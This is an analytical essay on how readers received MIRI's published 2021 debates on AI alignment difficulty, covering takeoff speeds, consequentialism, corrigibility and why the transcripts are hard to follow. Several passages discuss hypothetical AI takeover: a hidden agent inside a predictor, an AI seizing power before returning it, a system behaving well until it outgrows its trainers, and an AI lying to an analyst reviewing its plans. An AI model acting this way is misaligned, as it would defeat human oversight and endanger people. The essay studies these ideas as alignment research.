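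To explain why a planner that only answers questions might be dangerous, Alexander imagined GPT-∞, a language model that continues any text perfectly. Given the opening of a paper that solves alignment, it would write the rest. It could also complete an account of what a malevolent superintelligence did in today's world, so it must contain an accurate model of such a mind. Alexander suggested that training might accidentally connect this inner model to GPT-∞'s output.

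Alexander's memorable GPT-∞ example gives a different reason for the danger than Yudkowsky did. Alexander attributed the danger to a hidden agent that might take over, whereas Yudkowsky, in a passage Alexander quotes, attributed it to "the structure of planning". Someone who learned the argument from this example might think removing the hidden agent would make the planner safe.

Like Shah, Alexander had trouble with probabilities. He came away convinced that a question-answering AI could turn into an agent by accident, but couldn't say whether the chance was 50% or 99%. When he asked Yudkowsky, he got the rule of thumb that if a great pessimist thinks a scheme is 99% likely to work, the real chance is maybe 50%, and if an optimist says 60%, the real chance is below 1%. Yudkowsky had given Shah a similar answer, using exploding rockets as the example. Both replies suggest that much of Yudkowsky's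 confidence comes from a general belief about how plans fail, which no summary of his arguments about AI would convey.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander's third essay on Yudkowsky's disputes, presents a debate that was scattered across blog posts and chats as if it had all happened at once. Most of its material comes from Christiano's 2018 article and Yudkowsky's written reactions to it. Alexander found the live chat disappointing because the two men were on their best behaviour and spent most of it trying to find out where they disagreed. His essay sets out both positions in an orderly way and includes very little of their attempt to locate the disagreement.

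Alexander admitted that he couldn't make sense of Yudkowsky's comparison between self-improving AI and a nuclear reactor. He thought that ideas don't decay as neutrons do, and that any AI that keeps improving itself should count as past the threshold. He substituted a story in which Elon Musk replaces his brain with a computer and tinkers with it. Each improvement makes Musk better at finding the next, but he also uses up the easy ones first. Even with this version, Alexander saw no reason to expect a sudden jump.

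The idea of a threshold for self-improvement confused at least one other reader. In the comments on the Berkeley competition digest, a commenter wrote that if AI made research 10% better, its intelligence would go from 10 to 11, then 11.1, then 11.11, and level off. Another pointed out that adding 10% each time gives 10, 11, 12.1 and 13.31, which never levels off, and the first commenter agreed.

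Alexander included one exchange from the online comments that was clearer than most of the chat. Yudkowsky complained that gradualists point to a smooth trend in some test score and then expect the abilities people care about to improve smoothly too. Christiano replied that he would make predictions about whatever measure Yudkowsky cared about. As Alexander interpreted the exchange, a trend can help predict when a model will reach a certain score, but nobody knows which score comes with the ability to invent superweapons.

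The essay also gets the date of the Olympiad bet wrong. Alexander wrote that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether AI would win "before 2025", but Christiano's terms included the 2025 contest. AI first reached gold in July 2025, so Yudkowsky would have lost the bet that Alexander described.

Alexander concluded that, judging by what readers believed, Christiano had won "absolutely" and Yudkowsky "directionally". Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave Christiano's slow takeoff a 69% chance, down about 4% since the debate. In an informal survey, the median answer moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Christiano) to 9 (strong agreement with Yudkowsky). These figures show that the debate persuaded some people, but they don't measure whether readers could explain either argument.

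### Other digests of the takeoff debate

Shah thought Yudkowsky and Christiano had mostly talked past each other, so in issue 171 he listed the ideas behind each view separately instead of retelling the debate as an exchange. One idea on Yudkowsky's side was that a machine with 19 of its 20 parts may do nothing until someone adds the last. One idea on Christiano's side was that progress becomes smoother as people put in more effort, so semiconductors should improve more smoothly than machine translation, and machine translation more smoothly than coding assistants.

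Shah then found that he believed everything on both lists to some degree, and he wasn't sure that either man would strongly reject any of it. He presumed that they disagreed about claims nobody had yet made explicit, so the lists, even if accurate, don't explain why the two men were arguing.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, restated Christiano's view in a public comment by working out what it implied, and asked Christiano to correct him if he had it wrong. If AGI arrived in 2030, he wrote, the world economy should double between 2025 and 2028 and again in 2029, so growth should probably already be speeding up. He saw no sign of this. He said that Christiano and Cotra mostly took the lack of acceleration as a reason to doubt that AGI would come within ten years, while he mostly took it as a reason to doubt a slow takeoff.

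The newcomer who wrote the Berkeley digest discovered the debates through Alexander's essay and took the two basic positions from it. The digest covers a group conversation about forecasting, which it sorts under history, start-ups and differences between people. It also adds evidence from outside the log. AI Impacts had found ten large, well-supported jumps in 38 technological trends, but had looked for trends likely to contain them. A commenter who tried to correct for this estimated a rate of 24%. Shah argued that the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%, partly because nothing in AI resembles the entirely new physics behind nuclear weapons.

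The digest also clarifies an odd argument about Steve Jobs. Yudkowsky said that Jobs could offer almost any salary but still failed to find a successor who rivalled him. The argument is that human brains are much alike, so if progress is usually gradual, someone nearly as good should have existed. Yudkowsky concluded that gradualism sounds plausible but fails in practice. Christiano replied that differences between people were the wrong kind of evidence about progress in AI.

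The digest quotes Soares, who noticed a pattern in this. Yudkowsky and Bensinger got Jobs wrong when they applied Christiano's view, and Christiano and Karnofsky got start-ups wrong when they applied Yudkowsky's belief in undiscovered secrets. Each side could describe the other's view but couldn't use it to reach its supporters' conclusions.

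## What newcomers and other readers took from the conversations

Shah could question the speakers until he found his own mistakes. Most readers had only the published logs and the comment sections beneath them, where they began posting reactions in November 2021. Readers responded again in the question thread that MIRI opened in March 2022, and in reviews on LessWrong the next winter, when users looked back at the site's posts from 2021.

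These readers chose to comment, and nobody recorded their views beforehand, so usually the only evidence that a reader changed their mind is that reader's own account. The best evidence comes from a few threads in which someone states a view, gets an explanation and then states a different one.

### Arguments that readers understood better

One newcomer in the March thread, who described their view of the field as an outsider's impression, was "still very vague" on Yudkowsky's main counterargument to Ngo. They understood that saving the world takes a powerful search and that such a search is dangerous, but they couldn't see why this applied to alignment research. Part of the problem, getting a trained AI to pursue the goal its makers trained it on, seemed mathematical to them. They thought that if someone could state it as a theorem, a machine could look for the proof without knowing anything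 about people or the universe.

Yudkowsky replied that if people could state a theorem whose proof would save the world, they would be much closer to survival than they are. Still confused, the newcomer asked whether nobody could phrase the problem as a theorem, the proof wouldn't help much, the search for it was dangerous, or there was some other reason. Yudkowsky picked the first explanation and asked the newcomer how they would state a theorem saying that an AGI would put two strawberries, identical down to the cell, on a plate without destroying the world. He said anyone who could state it would have done "250% of the work" of aligning an AGI.

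Soares replied that the theorem would not help anyone if it showed that a program, given a true account of which actions lead to which outcomes, picks the best action. Mathematicians can already describe such a program, which compares every action and takes the best one. The newcomer accepted that much of the difficulty lies in specifying how good each action's results are, and restated their idea more modestly. A proof might yield an AI that reliably delivered the strawberries, "almost certainly while destroying the world". They still thought this might be progress, since nobody yet knew how to give an AI any chosen goal.

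This reader had read closely and remembered Yudkowsky telling Ngo that a theorem prover would be the obvious thing to build if one hard proof could save the world. They still needed to know why no such proof was available, and they found out by asking.

Similarly, a commenter on the first log agreed that once AIs can make good plans for the real world, someone will run one unsafely. But the commenter said that Yudkowsky seemed to be claiming that no trick would make such an AI safe, and that the argument for this "still isn't reaching me". A one-word reply confirmed that the commenter had the claim right.

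Another commenter explained that any request to an AI has to take some precise form, which will leave out part of what people want. The first commenter wasn't persuaded. They argued that if rewarding an AI for competent answers makes it competent at problems people can't follow, rewarding it for aligned answers should make it aligned there too. The other replied that almost any complicated long-term reward teaches competence, but very few teach alignment. The first commenter then concluded that an AI trained on imperfect rewards might behave well while it was weaker than its teachers and harm them once it was stronger, much as power corrupts people. They said they were moving towards the other's view. Yudkowsky gave Shah a similar reason at the end of the series.

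In both threads the log supplied the question, and a reply written for that particular reader supplied the answer.

Readers who already knew the field reported smaller gains. One, who annotated the first log in a Google Doc, had not seen Ngo's point about how little knowledge the genome passes on before. They also moved "a little" towards Yudkowsky's view that science and seizing power shouldn't be treated as separate abilities. But they couldn't see how Yudkowsky had reached the idea that pushing an AI far enough along a single scale of problem-solving leads to a takeover.

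Readers also improved on the debaters' arguments. Yudkowsky and Ngo had both accepted the point about the genome. A commenter objected that most of the human genome is junk, so space can't be scarce. A second replied that junk needs no upkeep, whereas selection has to protect every useful gene from mutation. The first agreed, but said this makes each gene a burden without limiting how many an animal can carry. Ngo then separated three claims he had conflated: getting knowledge from parents' brains into the genome is hard, getting it from the genome into a child's brain is hard, and large genomes are hard to maintain. He added that he would be wrong if inheriting more knowledge weren't useful, which is the kind of test he had repeatedly asked Yudkowsky for in September.

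Another commenter objected to Yudkowsky's use of John von Neumann as an example of a mathematician who also thought in terms of utility. Von Neumann was terrified of dying, they wrote, yet he overate all his life and supposedly wrecked a car about once a year. The reply was that nobody had called humans perfect planners. Human plans work to the extent that the thinking behind them resembles consequentialism, and the resemblance can be partial.

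### A general principle, and Shah's counterexample

Vaniver, a LessWrong regular, tried to state a principle from the last log more precisely. Yudkowsky had told Shah that any consistent story about how an AI works gives less hope than freely combining the features one would like it to have. Vaniver thought either everyone in AI safety should hold this principle or Vaniver was deeply confused about something.

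They and Shah tested it on whole numbers. Half of all numbers are even and half are odd, so someone who treats the two properties as independent will estimate that a quarter of numbers are both. The true share is zero. This is the mistake Yudkowsky attributes to optimists, since each feature is possible but the combination isn't. Shah replied with numbers that are even and divisible by four. The same method gives a half times a quarter, or one in eight, but the true share is one in four. The method can therefore overestimate or underestimate, depending on whether the features make each other less or more likely.

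Vaniver's real-world example was cultured meat, where a bigger vat does better on some measures and a smaller one on others, but forecasters assume progress on all of them. Shah's was the OpenAI system that learned to play the video game Dota. People had listed planning, teamwork and understanding cause and effect as separate obstacles, and the system overcame all of them with a fairly ordinary training method.

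Vaniver still suspected that people looking for solutions mostly make the first kind of error. Shah thought the principle true but weak, because combining the most hopeful features of all would put the chance of doom near zero, and his own estimate was far above that. His counterexample seems to rule out the principle as a general reason for pessimism. It leaves open the question Yudkowsky and Ngo had been arguing about, which is whether safety and power in an AI are more like even and odd or like two and four.

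### A picture of how experts disagree

Some readers valued the logs mainly as a view of experts at work. One wrote in the March thread that it was good to have a normally private kind of discussion in public. The reviewer of the log in which Tallinn comments on the first debate called it a fascinating look at how insiders talk. They noticed that Tallinn would ask a question, Yudkowsky would answer at length, and Tallinn would then say he had asked something else. They were less impressed by the content, which they thought came down to the question Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued over in 2008, with little progress since.

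An outsider could learn which questions were in dispute without following the arguments. The blog post *What is AI alignment about* (2022) is by someone who had read only bits and pieces of the logs and who saved, for future reference, Bensinger's list of questions on which people in the field disagree. One question is whether the difficulty of alignment is like that of writing a secure operating system that works on the first try, like that of the engineering and logistics of the Manhattan Project, or both.

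Issa Rice used his personal wiki, Issawiki, to pick out two cruxes that Soares had raised in mid-September: whether weak AI could end the danger, and whether people would have a fairly long period to study such AI and learn from it. Rice also reconstructed Ngo's written case for optimism as a single chain. In his version, AGI is hard, which leaves time for narrower AI to improve and misbehave in ways that alarm governments, and the United States and China then halt work on AI outside a joint project. Ngo's paper contains all these steps but never connects them this way, and Rice said he was reading between the lines and might not fully understand it.

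Readers didn't always agree on what a speaker had claimed. Donald Hobson was surprised by Yudkowsky's assertion that nanotechnology requires a dangerous superintelligence. He imagined a narrow network trained to predict how atoms behave, with an interface for dragging them into place and an optimiser for improving the resulting motors. Another commenter, Gram Stone, had understood Yudkowsky to say only that a superintelligence would be enough to produce nanotechnology. Bensinger was fairly confident that Yudkowsky thought AGI was both enough and, in practice, necessary. If Yudkowsky had claimed only that AGI was enough, his claim would not rule out Ngo's hopes for weaker systems.

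Some readers found familiar terms less clear after reading the logs. One commenter asked what it meant to say that a consequentialist funnels history towards an outcome. The phrase could mean that the system keeps producing one result where an observer would have thought many possible, or that it contains machinery that imagines options, evaluates them and chooses. The commenter took MIRI to be claiming that only such machinery can produce the behaviour, and pointed to fires and black holes as apparent exceptions. Yudkowsky told them to forget the word "consequentialist" and start from the behaviour, just as one should understand the physical concept of work before studying engines. The commenter replied that people had quite possibly learned what work is by thinking about engines.

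Ngo and Yudkowsky had argued about consequentialism for weeks without drawing this distinction. It matters because Ngo could accept that powerful plans steer the world while doubting that every system able to write one must do so by searching for outcomes. The term "corrigibility" was similarly confusing. The commenter dxu wrote that after reading the newer logs they were less sure they knew what it was, and the answers listed several definitions from different research groups.

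### Discouragement

In March 2022, a new mathematics graduate who was about to start a doctorate in computer science asked Yudkowsky how to enter the field at what he would consider a very late stage. They felt they lacked the technical skills and probably would for a few more years. Yudkowsky answered that he had no such advice at the moment and that it wasn't clear to him what made a difference any more. Someone asked whether he had advice even for the one world in ten that might not be doomed, and another reader posted only a sad face.

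Other participants were more encouraging than Yudkowsky when someone asked roughly what share of people could do useful alignment work. Christiano guessed that in the short term, the theoretical research he cared about had about as high a bar as a tenure-track job at a top university, though he thought more people could help as the field grew. Shah set the bar much lower. He would fund most people who could get into a machine learning doctoral programme anywhere, and about as many others, provided they had good mentors and worked full-time, but he said there were too few mentors. The person who had asked called this "super helpful". A student who read only Yudkowsky's reply would have come away with a very different idea of their prospects, and the difference had little to do with the arguments in the logs.

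One reader, who had finished every log a few hours earlier, reported an intense distrust of any alignment research agenda. They were not a newcomer, as they ran discussions meant to bring people into the field. They attributed the distrust to years of reading about alignment, and the logs seem to have confirmed it. They were struck by a passage in which Yudkowsky explains why he is pessimistic that other people can notice what will kill them unless he prompts them with most of the answer. They had also winced at the discussion of corrigibility, which made it look as if experts had been talking past each other all along.

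The same comment ends by thanking MIRI. The reader felt more desperate to make progress and said this was an extra push to publish more and ask more questions. They also wanted to build a reference site to explain everything. The reader evidently both distrusted existing research and wanted to do some of their own.

Karl von Wendt asked Yudkowsky whether he would destroy the world if he were superintelligent. Yudkowsky said that by the standard of natural selection he would, since he would transform the world in many ways, none of them aimed at copying his DNA. Other humans would do well only because he happened to end up wanting them to. He meant this to illustrate how training goes wrong, but von Wendt found it a bit reassuring. He took it to show that a brain can contain a goal that doesn't end in doom, even if nobody knows how to copy that goal into a machine. Alex Turner, an alignment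 researcher, called the question excellent and thought that how humans form their values was among the most neglected subjects in the field.

### Habryka's review

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had helped prepare the first log for publication, gave the fullest account of any reader. In his review of that log, he wrote that it might be the best of the series and that he was confused about how to relate to the series as a whole. He loved the series because Yudkowsky and Soares said things he found important and obvious, and because it contained many of the main arguments for why alignment is hard.

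The argument felt "kind of closed off" to him. Anyone who believes it finds it much harder to get a grip on alignment, and much of what people call alignment work stops feeling real. Many of the people he talked to found the case for difficulty compelling, but he thought the way the field is organised left it unable to act on that case. Many people's jobs and funding depend on the arguments being false. If the arguments are true, researchers lose most of their common ground about what to do next, and it is no longer obvious that the world needs alignment organisations or student groups. People who believe the arguments have little to offer one another, so they don't form a coalition.

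Habryka then said that for two years he had invested in a community that couldn't take these arguments seriously and whose plans assumed they were false. He now thought this had mostly made the world worse. In his view, the community was too hopeful about the benefits of solving various machine-learning problems. It also expected to improve the odds by building good relations with the leading AI companies, which in practice meant giving them resources to go faster. He called his investment in the community one of the biggest mistakes of his life, and thought that engaging with the logs more closely, or discussing them more, would have prevented it.

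Habryka wished the logs had been more accessible, or had given him more permission to act on their conclusions. Yudkowsky and Soares spend most of their time telling sceptics why various proposals won't work. Habryka wanted a conversation that started from the pessimistic view and focused on what to do next. He suggested pairing Yudkowsky with Soares or with John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher.

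A commenter pointed out in his defence that the log hadn't existed two years earlier. Habryka answered that he had helped edit an early version and had probably seen it eighteen to twenty months before. That can't be quite right, since the first session was only about sixteen months before the winter of the reviews. He added that he had set many of his plans in motion before publication anyway.

He says he already found the argument obvious, so his testimony, though sincere and unusually specific, doesn't show that he learned it from the log. He had also read the text early and carefully enough to edit it, and he kept to his plans. Closer engagement could have changed them only by doing something that editing the log didn't. The dialogue he asked for would have been about what follows from the argument, which a clearer transcript of the same debate wouldn't have covered.

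Another commenter drew the opposite lesson. They thought GPT models had undercut Yudkowsky's case by showing that a system can be fairly intelligent without being an agent. They still feared that companies would turn such systems into agents because agents don't have to wait for people, and companies have since done so.

### Work that readers wrote in response

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, wrote *Consequentialism & Corrigibility* shortly after the first log came out and partly in response to it. Byrnes answered the argument that an AI pursuing an outcome will resist correction by distinguishing preferences about the state of the world after a course of action from preferences about what happens along the way. For example, an AI that wants people to end up in control could seize power first and hand it back later, but an AI that wants people to remain in control has no reason to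 do that.

Byrnes proposed combining a preference for humans to remain in control with the AI's other goals, and in March he asked whether anyone thought the approach was fundamentally doomed rather than dependent on hard open problems. A commenter objected that anyone who could safely specify "humans remain in control" would already have solved alignment. They also disliked averaging the goals, because more paperclips could then make up for less human control. Byrnes answered that the combination needn't be a simple average and could include a minimum level of control, though he considered the right formula an open question. His proposal directly addresses the argument about corrigibility, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's other worry, that nobody knows how to give an AI the preference they have chosen.

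One reader wrote out their understanding of the argument that corrigibility is unnatural and asked others to improve it. Another asked how it could be right to become more pessimistic now on the grounds that any further details would make one more pessimistic later. Bensinger answered with the example of someone who vaguely imagines that one of their siblings will take out the rubbish, then remembers that Alice is away, Bob never does it and Carol is busy. If every possible story leads to the same conclusion, you can draw that conclusion without knowing which story is true.

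A commenter named lhc then posted a draft working through the mathematics. The underlying rule is that today's probability is the average of the probabilities you would hold after learning the details, weighted by how likely each set of details is. If four stories cover all the possibilities and each gives a 90% chance of failure, the chance of failure is already 90%. The person who had asked accepted the rule but said the hard part was showing that the list of stories is complete. Optimists and pessimists about AI disagree about whether that list is complete.

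Scott Alexander wrote about the logs as a reader and later joined the conversations in a chat with Yudkowsky. He asked how hard it is to get the right goals into an AGI and when AI systems behave as consequentialists.

### Votes, links and audio editions

LessWrong's users voted on the posts of 2021 after a year to reconsider them. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* reports 238 voters and 452 nominated posts, 149 of which received at least one review. The first log finished in the top ten. *Prizes for the 2021 Review* ranked posts mainly by a score that gave established users three times the weight of others. It says the log stood apart from the silver-prize winners in the voting but still got a prize. The judge who awarded it found the log fairly hard to read and short on easily digestible takeaways.

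A high rank shows that regular users of the site thought the log was important. It is weak evidence of what newcomers thought, since their votes counted for less, or of how much anyone had understood. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a finished technical report from Christiano's research group, came fourth, so voters that year also valued alignment research that wasn't presented as a raw transcript.

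People have kept going back to the series. Later posts linked to the question thread on MIRI's series, and as late as November 2024 someone cited it in a discussion of whether Yudkowsky had answered critics of his analogy with evolution. The Nonlinear Library, a podcast of machine-read forum posts, carried the conversations early on, and some listeners offered about $230 to anyone who would give each speaker a different voice. Barnett's 2025 audio edition includes a reminder that the conversations date from 2021. The last log runs for two hours and 46 minutes.

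### Experiments on learning from other people's dialogue

The nearest controlled evidence comes from research on teaching. In *Why Students Learn More From Dialogue- Than Monologue-Videos*, Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian (2017) ran two studies in which pairs of college-age students watched a tutor either teaching one learner or lecturing alone. In both studies, the pairs who watched the dialogue learned more. They could do as well as the learner in the video, whose questions and mistakes gave them something to work through together. An earlier experiment by Chi, Roy and Hausmann (2008) compared five ways of studying physics problems and found that pairs who watched a tutoring session learned about as much as the students tutored in person.

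These results favour dialogue, but the tutor in such a video knows the answer, the learner wants to learn it, and the researchers can mark a test afterwards. Ngo and Yudkowsky were both experts, neither came to be taught, and they finished without agreeing on an answer. Their readers also mostly worked through many hours of text alone. The comment threads were more like the experiments. When the newcomer asked about theorem provers, Yudkowsky and Soares explained a single point, and the newcomer kept telling them where the explanation failed until it worked. Anyone else with the same confusion could read along.

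## Why many readers found the transcripts frustrating and hard to follow

Issa Rice managed to extract the cruxes of the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, but wrote on his wiki that he found the 14 September session frustrating to read. He thought the speakers spent too much of it on how people ought to reason and too little on AI. Ngo asked questions without saying what he believed, so Rice couldn't tell why Ngo was asking them, and the conversation felt "jerky" to him. Rice liked Soares's moderation but wished Soares had been much firmer about choosing topics and keeping the other two to them.

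Rice was no happier with the paper Ngo wrote eleven days later. He had expected an explicit case for optimism, but found a meandering series of points that mostly had no obvious connection to it. He finished the paper wondering what the case was, and had to skip around it several times to piece one together.

Rice is one reader, and he commented on only two of the twelve logs, but his complaints are specific enough to check against the text, and other readers had similar trouble.

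### Different plans for the same conversation

Four minutes into the first session, Yudkowsky told Ngo that people who think alignment shouldn't be hard often have a procedure in mind and don't realise that one of its steps is hard. He said he might poke around for that step. This approach didn't fit Ngo's position, because Ngo replied that he had no particular procedure in mind and was simply uncertain how hard the problem would turn out to be.

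Yudkowsky noticed the problem when he reread the log in November. In his note about looking evasive, he wrote that he thought he had often answered Ngo's questions later, though perhaps not in the same part of the log. He also wrote that it would have looked better if they had both stated their positions first, or if he had stuck to answering questions. He called the mismatch a minor hiccup.

On 14 September, Yudkowsky invited Ngo to say more about how Yudkowsky might be wrong about consequentialism. Ngo answered that he had mostly been trying to clarify Yudkowsky's models, not make specific claims of his own, and preferred to continue that way. Half an hour later, Yudkowsky was still guessing at Ngo's objection. He suspected that Ngo had a specific idea about why consequentialism might not apply, and wondered whether he had accidentally refuted it. Ngo said that wasn't his objection, but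 that he did have some more specific ideas. Soares put them on the agenda for after the break, but the speakers never got to them that day.

Ngo had good reason to ask questions, since he wanted to understand a view he found unconvincing. But readers who don't know what Ngo thinks can't tell whether he is asking for information or raising an objection, so they can't judge whether Yudkowsky has answered him.

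### Long answers and late answers

In the first session, Ngo asked whether his idea of AIs with great understanding but little agency was a crux for Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky replied that he would have learned "very new and very exciting facts about intelligence" if someone showed him that certain problems he considered search problems were not. A commenter quoted this exchange and complained that Yudkowsky could have said yes or no. The commenter gave up before the end of the log and was puzzled that such a prolific writer could be so bad at explaining his own field to another expert.

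Someone replied that Yudkowsky's answer was basically a yes, with an explanation of what he was saying yes to. They thought a plain yes would have been less clear because "agentic" was vague. The original commenter said they had never wanted one-word answers, only for speakers to show which way they leaned before elaborating.

The commenter's own definition of "agentic" supports Yudkowsky's reply. The commenter meant an AI that makes detailed plans, looks for ways to get them carried out (for instance, by lying to the analyst reading them), and then acts. Ngo had meant something looser, so a bare yes would have meant different things to the two of them. Still, Yudkowsky could easily have begun with "Yes, in this sense." Another reader quoted the same sentence from Yudkowsky and called the framing helpful.

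An exchange on 14 September shows how long a reader may have to wait for an answer. At 14:29, Ngo asked what was the least impressive technology that Yudkowsky was confident would not arrive before AGI killed everyone. He mistakenly typed "most" instead of "least", which led to a joke about Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that enclose a star. Yudkowsky then discussed economic growth, and at 14:40 Ngo pointed out that he hadn't asked about growth. Yudkowsky answered at 14:45 with the example of two identical strawberries, which he later put to the newcomer in the March thread. Ngo called this answer useful.

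Soares stepped in several times between the question and the answer to explain what he thought each speaker meant, and Yudkowsky gave his example right after the last attempt. This supports Rice's wish for firmer moderation. Soares had deliberately intervened little. He joked at the end of the first session that the other two were doing all his jobs for him, and he opened the second by saying he would mostly stay out of the way again.

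### Answers meant for someone else

Yudkowsky objected to people naming his "main argument" because he adapts what he says to the listener's doubts. In the note at the top of the first log, he recalled that he used to have to argue that superintelligence was possible at all, whereas people close to Open Philanthropy now got stuck on other things. Soares wrote on 12 September that Yudkowsky saw consequentialism more as an obvious background fact than as a particularly central point, and that they had spent so long on it because many people in their community disagreed.

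The transcripts are less helpful to readers whose doubts differ from Ngo's. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked why it would be much harder to align nanomachines that melt GPUs than to align self-driving cars, and whether the nanomachines were supposed to be AIs. Someone explained that the problem was to align the AI that builds them. Yudkowsky had written that nanomachines operating in the open world would take "tons and tons of alignment work", which is easy to misread as being about aligning the nanomachines themselves. Ngo evidently knew what Yudkowsky meant and didn't ask him to clarify.

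Some of Yudkowsky's remarks weren't really meant for Ngo. On 14 September, he complained at length about the "typical Other" in effective altruism, who he thought had no experience finding a simple structure that explains many unlike cases. He later agreed in the comments that Ngo was in many ways an innocent bystander to things Yudkowsky was saying to other people. Vaniver wrote in MIRI's March thread that Yudkowsky also matches a statement to a pattern he has seen before and responds to the reasoning he associates with that pattern, which is only sometimes the reasoning the speaker used.

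### Private references

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum are likely to know "consequentialism" as a theory of ethics. One of them asked what the word meant as used in the first log, and another asked whether someone had invented this meaning. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky probably had, and traced his usage to a 2007 blog post.

A glossary would fix that problem, but not all the references are single words. At 13:32 on 14 September, Yudkowsky told Ngo to "just look at the water". This refers to a story by the physicist Richard Feynman about students who had learned that light reflected from "a medium with an index" is polarised, but who didn't realise that this included sunlight reflected off water. Yudkowsky had told Ngo the story six days earlier, in a different log. Readers who start with the second log see Yudkowsky suddenly mention water during an argument about utility theory.

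The log of 4 October is even harder for a newcomer to follow. Ngo and Yudkowsky begin by discussing whether GPT-3 supports "Paul's view", and Yudkowsky answers that it is some evidence for "the Dario viewpoint". Paul is Paul Christiano, and Dario is presumably Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Ngo also asks how they should proceed, since Yudkowsky thinks it would be wrong to directly explain his model of how chimpanzees and humans differ, a model that new readers won't know exists.

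Sometimes the context a reader lacks is a whole book. MIRI's background list includes Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria*, about when to trust experts and institutions, along with other longer works. When Ngo pressed him about predictions, Yudkowsky answered that he had already written about this in the Sequences, the blog essays that became *Rationality: A–Z*. Ngo said he was familiar with those essays, which was why Yudkowsky's position surprised him. Readers who don't know the essays can't follow Yudkowsky's answer or see why his position surprised Ngo.

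Experts also tend to leave out the examples that beginners need. Shah said in the March thread that he relies heavily on concrete examples when learning a subject, such as holding up fingers to add three and two as a child, and uses them less as he masters it. Everyone in the conversations had long since stopped relying heavily on concrete examples to think about alignment.

### Broken threads and length

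The first session ended with Yudkowsky suggesting they resume with why he thought obedience was a less natural goal for an AI than making paperclips. Three days later, Ngo said this was probably a less useful place to start and proposed another topic. The closest thing to that explanation is Soares's laser analogy, which he wrote in a Google Doc four days after that.

Questions also go unanswered for long stretches within a session. On 14 September, Ngo offered a prompt about geopolitics at 13:03 and also asked, in passing, for a quick response about utility theory. The response on utility theory took up most of the next hour. Ngo returned to his earlier question at 14:04, pointed back to his questions at 14:22 after a digression about Covid, and got his answers at 14:24.

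The order of the series adds a larger gap, because six other logs, most of them about takeoff, come between Ngo's session of 14 September and his paper of 25 September. Bensinger describes the sequence as chronological on the series page, but MIRI also grouped the logs by speaker.

One reader needed an hour to read the first ninety minutes of chat, roughly 3,500 words that would take about fifteen minutes at an ordinary reading speed. At the slower pace, the whole series would take more than fifty hours. The words are mostly easy, so the extra time presumably goes to working out which earlier message someone is answering and what they meant by a term.

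### What caused the trouble

The chat format may have made the transcripts harder to follow, since two people who type at once answer each other out of order, but Rice's harshest criticism was of a written paper, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. In it, Ngo finally stated his own beliefs, which should have fixed the fault Rice had found in the chat, and he could plan what he wrote. But the paper opens with an observation about chess and other "grand challenges", and doesn't explain how its points add up to a reason for hope. Soares also wrote his notes of 12 September between sessions, and they are among the clearest passages in the series because he was trying to get one argument across.

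More editing would have helped. An editor could have explained who Paul and Dario were, shown readers where questions are answered, and put Ngo's paper next to the debate it continues. But it is difficult to shorten the logs without losing the reasoning. Under the 14 September log, a reader asked for a brief summary for context. Bensinger wrote several hundred words as a simplified dialogue, which he called "comically oversimplified". The reader said it helped a little but was still too long. The shortest version offered was accurate but left out all the arguments, saying only that the two men disagree about how hard alignment is and try to resolve this by discussing things that might underlie the disagreement.

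Cuts can also misrepresent a speaker. When Ngo summarised the second session, he kept a line in which Yudkowsky said he was really not sure he could explain how he knew something, but left out the long attempt at an explanation that followed. Yudkowsky pointed out that this gave a false picture of how much he would try to explain, and Ngo deleted the line.

Christiano attributed much of the difficulty to style. He wrote in the March thread that he and Yudkowsky differ moderately in how they think and a great deal in how they communicate, partly because they have different standards for good discussion. Yudkowsky's style was hard to change even when he wanted to. During the session of 14 September, he worried that the conversation had become too general and said it would be better to start from specific ideas. Afterwards he was surprised at "how poorly I did at staying concrete after saying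 that aloud", and nominated Soares to point it out next time.

As Rice thought, firmer moderation would probably have made that session easier to read. Yudkowsky wanted someone to take on the "thankless job" of shutting down every digression into abstractions. Ngo was less sure, because some of the abstractions seemed to him important to the argument. His doubt was reasonable. If Yudkowsky was confident because of a general theory and Ngo distrusted that theory, banning the subject would have made the log more readable but removed the main disagreement.

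The comments under the same log allow a rough test of how much the format mattered. Readers there continued the argument about expected utility theory, with time to write full paragraphs and choose their examples. One of them gave Ngo the kind of prediction he had been asking for. Bacteria can often convert substance A into B and also B into A, which uses energy. If bacteria use their resources efficiently, they should shut down one of the two pathways, depending on which substance is scarce. More generally, a biologist should be able to assign every substance in the cell a value so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. The commenter had not seen any experiments on this, so it was an advance prediction.

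The bacteria example is much easier to grasp than anything Yudkowsky said about utility that day, but readers kept arguing about it. The commenter who gave it had added that if the prediction failed, the cell was probably doing something useful that nobody had noticed yet. Another reader objected that this seemed to protect the theory from ever being wrong. The first commenter answered that if biologists looked and found nothing they had missed, it would be a very big strike against the theory. A third commenter, dxu, then argued that some theories are so well founded that a critic has to show exactly where they break, and that asking for advance predictions was a shortcut. The objector thought that anyone who applies a theory to a new field should have to justify doing so.

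Even with better prose, more patience and a good example, readers arrived at the same dispute over who has to prove what. Ngo and Yudkowsky's habits explain why it took so long to see what they disagreed about, but not why the disagreement persisted. Ngo wrote in the comments that he now had a reasonable outline of what Yudkowsky meant by consequentialism. He still didn't know whether Yudkowsky found the idea more compelling because he understood it better, or because the two of them treated abstractions differently.

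### The case for publishing them raw

Some readers had less trouble. One commenter, who was much more optimistic than Yudkowsky about whether AI systems would generalise to dangerous abilities, found this a "relatively legible" area of disagreement and replied with their own position. Someone who was helping to run the machine-read podcast, and so was not an independent judge, found the conversations pretty easy to follow by listening, even with one voice for all the speakers. Listening may well suit the logs, because a listener can't keep scrolling back for a missing answer and has to wait for it, as the speakers did.

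MIRI said it left the transcripts raw to provide a "relatively unfiltered snapshot" of debates about alignment. When LessWrong promoted the first log, the notice's writer praised its attempt to bridge a large gap in understanding and said that even "bridging some distance about the distance" was valuable. The writer also hoped to make such dialogues easier to hold and publish, and LessWrong later built software for them.

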